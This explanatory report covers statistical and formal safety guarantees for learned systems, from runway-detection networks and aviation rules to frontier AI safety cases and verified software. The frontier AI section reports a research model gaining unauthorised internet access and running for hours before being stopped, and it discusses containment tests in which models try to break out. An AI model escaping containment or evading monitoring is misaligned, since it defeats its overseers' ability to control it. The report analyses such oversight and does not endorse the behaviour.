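A limit on the average error does little to limit the rare, large errors that matter most for a landing. Assuming that the errors follow a normal distribution does limit them. For the position of the runway threshold, the number with the widest spread, the assumption implies that errors larger than five predicted standard deviations occur in at most about 1 image in 100 million. Without it, a million independent images with no such error would rule out only rates above 3 in a million, at 95% confidence. The assumption therefore makes the claim about 300 times stronger. But Balduzzi and colleagues found that a normal distribution fit the errors worst at the extremes.

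Successive images from one approach are also not independent. If each approach takes three minutes, 46 hours of flight contain about 930 approaches. In the extreme case, where each approach counts as a single result, the margin of 0.029 grows to nearly 1, and a record with no failures rules out only failure rates above about 1 approach in 300.

The number of different runways also matters, because most of the bias in the network's errors on the validation data came from runways absent from the training data. Balduzzi and colleagues left one runway out of the calculation because the network's errors there were clearly biased, most likely for lack of training data. That is reasonable when illustrating a method, but in a safety case the claim would also have to exclude such runways, and someone would need a way to recognise them before landing there.

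Balduzzi and colleagues distinguish between data that cover all the operating conditions and data that also match how often each condition occurs. Any performance guarantee depends on the data matching those frequencies. As a simple check of coverage, they divided each of three position measurements into 10 intervals, giving 1,000 combinations. About 700 contained at least one image, and the empty ones corresponded to flight situations too dangerous to collect data in. Adding three more measurements, such as the height of the sun, would raise the total to a million. They conclude that their data are not complete enough, with gaps including desert backgrounds and runways wider than 50 metres.

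The flight tests also exposed a failure that no bound on the network's error would have covered. The system made 18 approaches in Florida in March 2021 and generally performed well, but during the second flight it gave slightly inaccurate guidance because the runway database contained incorrect data.

How strong the evidence has to be depends on what the network is used for. If the system only advises a pilot in good visibility, Balduzzi and colleagues classify undetected wrong guidance as "major", because the pilot can see the runway and correct the approach. If the aircraft lands itself, they classify the same error as "catastrophic" and say that an independent monitor is needed to reduce the risk. Without the monitor, the network might have to meet a target such as one failure in a billion hours, which is far beyond what testing can show.

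### From research to aviation rules

None of these reports is a rule. CoDANN II includes a disclaimer that it creates no expectations about future certification, and the report by Balduzzi and colleagues states that it is not FAA policy.

In 2024, EASA published Issue 2 of its concept paper, which gives guidance for systems that assist people or work with them under human oversight. In objective LM-04, EASA asks applicants for quantifiable generalisation bounds, and in a later objective it asks them to check those bounds on the test data. The paper identifies statistical learning theory as a source of such bounds but doesn't prescribe a formula or a number of samples.

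Regulators can ask for a bound more easily than they can explain how to provide a useful one. EASA acknowledges that its concept papers left several areas where more research was needed to find "efficient and practicable means of compliance". It therefore oversaw a two-year study, Machine Learning Application Approval (MLEAP), which Airbus Protect, the French measurement laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis carried out. According to EASA, the study's three main subjects included guarantees of generalisation and whether data are representative. The final report, *Machine Learning Application Approval*, states that its views are those of its authors and not necessarily the agency's.

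Some engineers want to avoid statistical confidence levels altogether. Clavière's *Ensuring Machine Learning Generalization in Avionics Using Formal Methods* presents a method from the aircraft supplier Collins Aerospace for mathematically proving a limit on the generalisation error, so an unlucky sample can't make the guarantee false.

Binding rules have taken longer. In November 2025, EASA opened a consultation on NPA 2025-07, its first formal proposal for trustworthy AI. A joint committee of the standards bodies SAE and EUROCAE has been writing a process standard, known as ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe, for aircraft products that contain AI. In 2021, Balduzzi and colleagues expected the standard by the end of 2022, but it was still a draft in 2025.

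The FAA has continued to support research on how to argue that learned systems are safe. *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (2026) applies a method called Overarching Properties to a system that lines an aircraft up with the runway. DAL A is the strictest design assurance level, for functions whose failure could be catastrophic. The method uses arguments with explicit premises to identify and reduce risks, so it resembles a safety case more than a checklist.

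No approved aircraft product appears to have a published assurance argument that relies on a learning bound.

### Cars, general guidance and the EU AI Act

Outside aviation, the main documents leave the choice of statistical method to the developer. AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) is 2021 guidance from researchers at the University of York on building the part of a safety case that concerns a learned component. UL 4600 is a voluntary standard for driverless vehicles and similar products, and ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, covers AI in road vehicles. The EU's AI Act is a law that sets duties for AI systems it classes as high-risk.

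| Document | What it asks about data and performance | Learning-theory bound |
|---|---|---|
| EASA concept paper | Complete and representative data, and a check of the bounds on test data | Asked for, in non-binding guidance |
| AMLAS | Justified requirements for the data, and verification on data not used in development | Not required, but could serve as evidence |
| UL 4600 | A safety case, and monitoring of whether its assumptions hold in use | Not required, but could serve as evidence |
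| ISO/PAS 8800 | An assurance argument, and management of datasets throughout their life | Not required, but could serve as evidence |
| EU AI Act | Sufficiently representative data, and an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness | Not mentioned |

This flexibility is useful because a fixed number of test miles would be too many for a slow delivery robot and too few for a lorry on a motorway. But it also puts more responsibility on reviewers, who would have to notice if a developer presented a tight bound that assumes independent samples when the data came from a few long recordings.

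UL 4600 emphasizes monitoring after release. Developers must choose indicators that would show if an assumption in the safety case had become false. For the warehouse robot, one indicator might be the share of working hours spent in dim light. If that share rose from zero to 30%, the engineer would know that her 3,000 tests no longer represented the robot's working conditions, even if the robot hadn't yet missed anyone.

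The AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to assess the quantity and suitability of the data they need, and to state the system's accuracy in its instructions. It doesn't specify what accuracy is appropriate or how much data is enough. An amendment in 2026 postponed these duties to December 2027 for uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment, and to August 2028 for AI in products already covered by their own safety laws. Most of the duties don't apply directly to aircraft and cars, which come under separate EU legislation.

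### Safety cases for frontier AI

Developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models, have also begun to use the term "safety case". In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that companies should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that they are hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings new, complex behaviour. Its early guidelines cover technical safeguards, operational practices and investigations of incidents in which a model acted against its developers' intentions.

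In November OpenAI described its current practice in *Managing frontier AI risk*. A Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), gives the details. A model must pass one safety review before it moves from research to staff use and another before public release. OpenAI relies on four layers of protection: training the model to behave as intended, restricting what it can reach, blocking dangerous requests and actions, and monitoring. If one layer fails, another should prevent or limit the harm.

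The figures given for these protections are response times rather than failure rates. A central system can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of being ordered to. When a research model gained limited internet access on 20 September, monitoring detected it within 15 minutes and a person began to investigate three minutes later, but the job ran for another two and a half hours before staff stopped it. These figures measure how quickly the company can react to an escape it has noticed, but not how often escapes happen or how many go unnoticed.

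OpenAI tests its containment by having teams of its strongest models try to break out. Even 3,000 independent failed attempts, enough to rule out a success rate of 1 in 1,000 with 95% confidence, would be too few for large projects. OpenAI has used 10,000 agents on a single mathematical problem, and if each tried to escape once, a success rate just under 1 in 1,000 would produce almost 10 escapes on average. Lowering that average to 0.1 would require a rate of 1 in 100,000, and ruling out a higher rate would take about 300,000 failed attempts. The result would also apply only to models that search for weaknesses in the same way as the ones tested, and a more capable model might find a route that none of them tried.

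## Arguments over the place of formal guarantees in a safety case

An engineer with a valid guarantee still has to decide how much of her safety case should rest on it. Some researchers want guarantees to be the main evidence that any powerful AI system is safe. Critics reply that every guarantee depends on a description of the world that nobody has proved accurate. Others would guarantee only a monitored component, or would treat the guarantee as one figure in a wider risk analysis.

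People disagree partly because they use "guarantee" for both proofs about code and statistical bounds. A proof about code shows that a program has a stated property for every input in a stated range, so it has no δ. A statistical bound limits how often something goes wrong under conditions like those sampled, and an unlucky sample can make it false. The warehouse engineer could prove that her robot's software never commands a speed above 1.5 metres per second. She can get only a statistical bound for the network that spots people, because nobody can write down which pixel patterns show a person.

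### Guarantees as the main evidence

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple and colleagues argue for relying mainly on guarantees. In their scheme, a world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier checks a proof that the system meets the specification within the model. For the warehouse robot, the world model would include braking distances and how fast people walk, and the specification might limit the chance of touching someone to one in a million per hour.

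The best argument for this approach is that checking a proof is much easier than finding one. An untrusted AI system can search for the proof, and a small, trusted program can check it. Ammann, in *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), gives the example of a Lyapunov function, which assigns a number to every state of a machine. If the number falls at every step until the machine reaches its target, the machine is stable. Finding such a function for a neural controller may take a lot of computation, but checking one takes far less.

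In *Provably Safe AI*, Max Tegmark would outlaw artificial general intelligence without quantitative safety bounds, just as it is illegal to sell drugs without them. But his comparison supports a weaker demand than proof, since the evidence for a drug comes from clinical trials on a sample of patients.

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency is spending £59 million on work on these ideas, according to its *Safeguarded AI* (2026). The programme began in mid-2024 under Dalrymple and ends in late 2027. It originally aimed to demonstrate AI working in safety-critical industries under mathematical guarantees. This was meant to build agreement that powerful AI should operate only through a "gatekeeper" that checks its proofs.

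That plan has changed. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that he stopped choosing a team to develop specialised AI for the programme because he now expected general-purpose models to gain many of the same abilities anyway. Ammann, who has since replaced him as director, reports that the £18 million set aside for that work went to verification tools instead. She also thinks timely international agreement on gatekeepers is less likely than before. ARIA has dropped a planned second round of projects on physical systems and is funding eight cybersecurity projects.

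ARIA attributes these changes to the speed of AI progress, not to difficulty modelling the physical world. But the programme will now produce evidence mostly about software, where even its critics accept that proofs work, and less about power grids and factories, which would have tested the disputed part of the idea.

### The unproved model of the world

Critics mainly argue that a proof applies to a mathematical description, which may be wrong. Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* illustrates this with the Perseverance lander, which reached Mars in 2021. Engineers used a formal tool to show that bugs in the onboard software would not make the lander fail. They had no proof that it would land, or that a faulty transistor wouldn't stop the computer. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes roughly 20% of the risk to software. On those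 figures, eliminating every software failure would reduce the failure rate only from 50% to about 40%.

Dickson also doubts that anyone could build the models that the most serious threats would require, or supply the data for them. In 2022, a leading simulation of a single, deliberately simple cell covered 20 minutes of its life. Predicting what a new virus does to a person would require modeling trillions of cells over years. Even with a perfect proof, someone would have to keep inspecting the machine to confirm that it still matched the one in the proof.

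A speaker who has maintained the software-testing library Hypothesis makes a similar objection in *Formal Verification is Overrated*. In his view, a world model and a specification only move the problem, because someone must then show that the model matches reality. He would rather spend the time asking directly what could go wrong. He still favours using AI to write formally verified tools, as part of a portfolio of safety work.

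Steve Omohundro, whose proposals Dickson criticises, replied in the comments on *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that engineers can design systems to be verifiable instead of having to verify arbitrary ones, as they already design bridges using well-tested models of materials. Another commenter objected that Dickson attacks a more ambitious proposal than the one Dalrymple and colleagues made. Proving that a DNA synthesiser can't make certain listed pathogens doesn't require simulating a human body. Not all advocates demand a failure rate of zero, since the specifications that Ammann describes can set an upper limit on the probability of harm.

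These replies work best when the specification concerns something the machine controls. Another comment on Dickson's essay gives the example of proving that a program never runs two motors in opposite directions. The commenter contrasts this with proving that the program never triggers an unknown bug in someone else's server, which would require a description of every server it might contact. Similarly, the warehouse engineer can specify a maximum speed, but she can't list every way a moving robot might startle a forklift driver.

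### What 123 verified libraries change

Until recently, the labor required for a proof was an obstacle even for software. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) puts the original verification of seL4, a small operating-system kernel, at about 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) that its model Claude had proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries.

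The project, a collaboration with the company Theorem, started from existing fuzz tests, which feed a program large numbers of varied inputs to see whether it crashes. The researchers turned each test into a specification, and Claude proved that the program would not crash on any input below 64 megabytes. The number of such inputs has more than 150 million digits, so testing could not cover them all. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports about 180 million lines of proof in total, or 900 times as many as for seL4. AI-written proofs may be wordier, so the ratio could overstate the difference in work. Claude also found hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed.

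This result weakens Dickson's prediction that AI would greatly help with verification against serious AI threats, which include software attacks, only once it reached superintelligence, if at all. It doesn't weaken his argument about the physical world. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) notes that the proofs cover 239 specified entry points and a modelled computer with a RISC-V processor and Linux.

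The parts that a proof leaves out can still fail. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes how fuzzing a verified compression program revealed a memory error in the runtime of Lean, the language in which the program was verified. Anthropic's proofs avoid some of this risk because they are about the compiled code, but they still depend on the model of the processor being right.

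If proofs took less work, the warehouse engineer might be able to verify the emergency-stop code, the speed limiter, the program that runs the neural network, and even the code that calculates her certificate. These proofs would not show that the network recognises people, because a network that classified every person as a shelf could still run without memory errors.

Making proofs easier to produce therefore makes the specification more important. Ammann expects trust to depend increasingly on specifications and assumptions as AI takes over the proving, and the programme is funding tools to help people examine them.

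### A network with a monitor

*What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) argues that a neural network can't support a safety guarantee by itself. Its failures are too easy to find, especially by deliberately altering the inputs, and exact verification methods don't scale to networks with millions of neurons. The paper proposes running the network alongside a monitor that rejects any input it can't confirm is acceptable.

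Their monitor works as follows:

1. Record how the network represents each known example internally.
2. Group similar examples and draw a box around each group. A box is positive if the network handled its examples correctly and negative if it did not.
3. When a new input arrives, accept the network's answer if the input falls in a positive box, and reject it if it falls in a negative one.

One level of the guarantee limits the error rate within each box, and the other concerns how reliably the monitor can place future inputs in the boxes. Bensalem and colleagues leave the mathematics of combining the two levels to future work.

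A simple version shows how much test data this might require. Suppose the monitor has 1,000 positive boxes, and the engineer wants 95% confidence that in every box the network is wrong on less than 1% of inputs. By the union bound, each box needs 986 test examples without an error, or almost a million in total. She can't simply reuse the examples that determined the boxes, because the method chose the boxes because they contained correct answers. If every box passes and the robot stops whenever an input falls outside them, she can be 95% confident that the network's error rate on the inputs it acts on is below 1%.

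The best argument for this approach is that an engineer can always make the monitor stricter. A monitor that rejects everything is perfectly safe, though the robot never moves. *Synthesizing Machine Learning Programs with PAC Guarantees via Statistical Sketching* (Bastani, 2021) applies the same idea to detecting pedestrians. Learning theory can show that a network is close to the best of its type, but even the best may detect pedestrians poorly. If false alarms are allowed, however, the theory can guarantee that a program will detect 95% of pedestrians, because reporting a pedestrian in every image would meet that target.

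The approach depends on having a safe action to fall back on. A warehouse robot can usually stop, but an aircraft about to land can't. The monitor can also share the network's weaknesses. If dim light makes the network misclassify a person as a shelf, its internal representation of the person may fall in a positive box for shelves.

### One figure in a risk analysis

Kaindl and Kramer (2020), in *Towards Probability-based Safety Verification of Systems with Components from Machine Learning*, give the guarantee a smaller role. They would use a bound on a network's error rate as an input to an ordinary hazard analysis, which compares the resulting risk with a tolerable hazard rate.

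Suppose the warehouse can tolerate one injury in 10,000 hours, the robot meets 20 people an hour, and one in every 100 people it misses is injured. In 10,000 hours the robot meets 200,000 people, so it can miss at most 100 of them, or 1 in 2,000. Showing this with 95% confidence takes about 6,000 test encounters without a miss. If one miss in 10 caused an injury, the test would need about 60,000 encounters. An error in the injury estimate can therefore matter as much as a loose statistical bound.

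This makes the guarantee useful even if it doesn't prove that the whole system is safe. Kaindl and Kramer suggest that the resulting safety case could even be better than current ones for conventional car software, which rely on careful development and don't estimate a probability of failure.

They acknowledge a weakness in their procedure. If the bound is too high, the developer adds training data, especially near misses, and tries again. But the bound requires data that match the conditions of use, and after these additions the data may no longer do so. Repeated attempts also increase the risk of error, since five attempts at 95% confidence can leave up to a 25% chance that at least one bound is false.

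An average error rate gives no protection against someone who searches for inputs that make the system fail, which is one reason advocates of guaranteed safe AI want proofs that cover every case. A risk analysis is also limited to the hazards that someone has thought of.

A bound that is too loose for a hazard analysis may still guide design. Kaindl and Kramer cite one that differed from the measured error by orders of magnitude but ranked networks in roughly the right order.

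### A certificate with its assumptions attached

The drone that flew among cylinders in a netted area had a certificate that it would fail in at most 11.4% of flights, with 99% confidence. If a company wanted to use that certificate in a safety case, the assessor would look for defeaters, which are reasons why even accurate evidence might not support the claim.

| Assumption | Evidence the company could attach | Possible defeater |
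|---|---|---|
| The 1,000 training courses are independent samples | The program that generated them, with its random settings | Many courses are small variations on a few layouts |
| Real flights come from the same distribution | A survey of obstacles at the sites where the drone will fly | The sites have larger obstacles, or thin wires that the survey missed |
| The simulator is faithful | 18 successes in 20 real flights | A motion-capture system replaced the obstacle sensor in those flights |

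The 1% in the certificate covers only the chance of an unlucky draw of training courses, not the chance that any of these assumptions is false.

Suppose the assessor still gives each assumption a 5% chance of being false after looking at the evidence. If these doubts are independent, the chance that at least one assumption is false is about 14%. Her confidence in the 11.4% limit is then about 85%, not 99%. Reducing δ a thousandfold, to 0.001%, would take fewer than twice as many simulated courses but raise her confidence by less than one percentage point. Testing the real obstacle sensor would probably be a better use of time.

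If she assumes that the drone always crashes when the certificate's limit doesn't hold, her probability of a crash on the next flight is about 25%. The 20 real flights were too few to confirm the certificate, but they can lower this estimate. The upper end of their 95% interval is a failure rate of about 32%. Using that instead of 100% as the worst case lowers the probability to about 14.5%, as long as the real flights resemble later use.

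The 5% figures are judgements, and another assessor might choose 1% or 20%. Such a calculation is probably most useful for deciding which doubt to investigate first. Reporting the result as "85% confidence" would overstate its precision.

### Whether δ can be added to the failure rate

Bastani keeps the certificate's two numbers separate because ε concerns new inputs, while δ concerns the data used to choose the program. Combining them into a claim that the drone fails at most 12.4% of the time would mix two different events.

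For a single flight, adding the 1% chance of a false certificate to the certified failure limit gives an upper limit that is valid on average over many repeats of the whole process. Each repeat would use new training courses and one new flight. At most 1% of the certificates would be false, so even if every flight with a false certificate crashed, the overall failure rate would exceed the average certified limit by at most one percentage point.

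Adding the 11.4% failure rate to the 1% chance that the limit doesn't hold is misleading when one policy is used repeatedly. Over 100 flights, a failure rate of 11.4% leads to about 11 failures on average. The 1% doesn't build up in the same way, because the company drew the training courses only once, so the limit holds either for all the flights or for none of them. A company with 1,000 identical drones therefore has a small chance of a problem across its whole fleet, which the combined figure of 12.4% doesn't show.

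Adding δ also fails if the company uses only the policies whose certificates meet its requirement. Suppose developers produce 1,000 certificates at 99% confidence, of which 10 are false, and only 50 meet the requirement. False certificates make policies look better than they are, so they are more likely to be among the 50. If all 10 are, 20% of the approved policies have false certificates.

For rare failures, the sum is far too cautious. After 3,000 runs without a failure, the engineer can claim a failure rate below 0.1% with 95% confidence. If she reads the 95% as her own degree of belief, which the statistics alone don't justify, she adds a 5% chance that the claim is false to the 0.1% failure rate and gets 5.1%. That figure would be right only if the robot always failed when the claim was false, but it has already succeeded 3,000 times. Someone who started with no information about the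 failure rate would put the chance of failure on the next run at about 0.03%. To get the sum below 0.1%, the engineer would need about 10,200 failure-free runs.

The safety case should therefore state ε and δ separately and explain how many certificates the developer tried to obtain.

### Constants tuned after the proof

A developer may also change a constant after proving the theorem, as most SafeOpt users do when they set β to 2. How to treat the change depends on what the constant does.

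Tuning a constant doesn't weaken the safety argument if the constant affects only how quickly the machine learns. If the safety proof uses the constant, the theorem supports the claim only when the new value still meets the theorem's conditions. The safety case could list what the new value implies, such as a limit on the norm in SafeOpt, as an assumption with its own evidence and defeaters. Otherwise, the theorem explains why the method is sensible, and the guarantee has to come from fresh tests of the finished controller.

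The guarantee can also cover tuning. Bastani's method leaves a program's decision thresholds blank, then fills them in with labelled data that was not used to train the network. The bound accounts for this tuning, and it stays useful because there are only a few thresholds and a cautious value is always available.

If the warehouse engineer chose freely among 100 detection thresholds, the union bound would raise the number of failure-free encounters she needs from about 3,000 to 7,600. That is practical if she can replay recorded encounters at each threshold.

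### What an assessor should ask to see

An assessor can't judge a guarantee from ε and δ alone. She should ask for:

- the full theorem, with the value of every constant and the reason for choosing it
- a dated record of all attempts to train, tune and certify a policy, including those that failed
- the number of independent units in the data, such as sites or shifts, as well as the number of runs
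- the evidence for each assumption, and the defeaters that the developer looked for
- proof that the certified version is the one running on the machine, and a plan for what happens after an update
- a description of what the monitor checks, and test results for the fallback action

She should also ask which images the percentage refers to. Bastani distinguishes between being right about 95% of all images and detecting the person in 95% of the images that contain one. If people appear in only 2% of the warehouse robot's images, a network that never detects anyone is right about the other 98%, so it meets the first target while missing every person in the robot's path.
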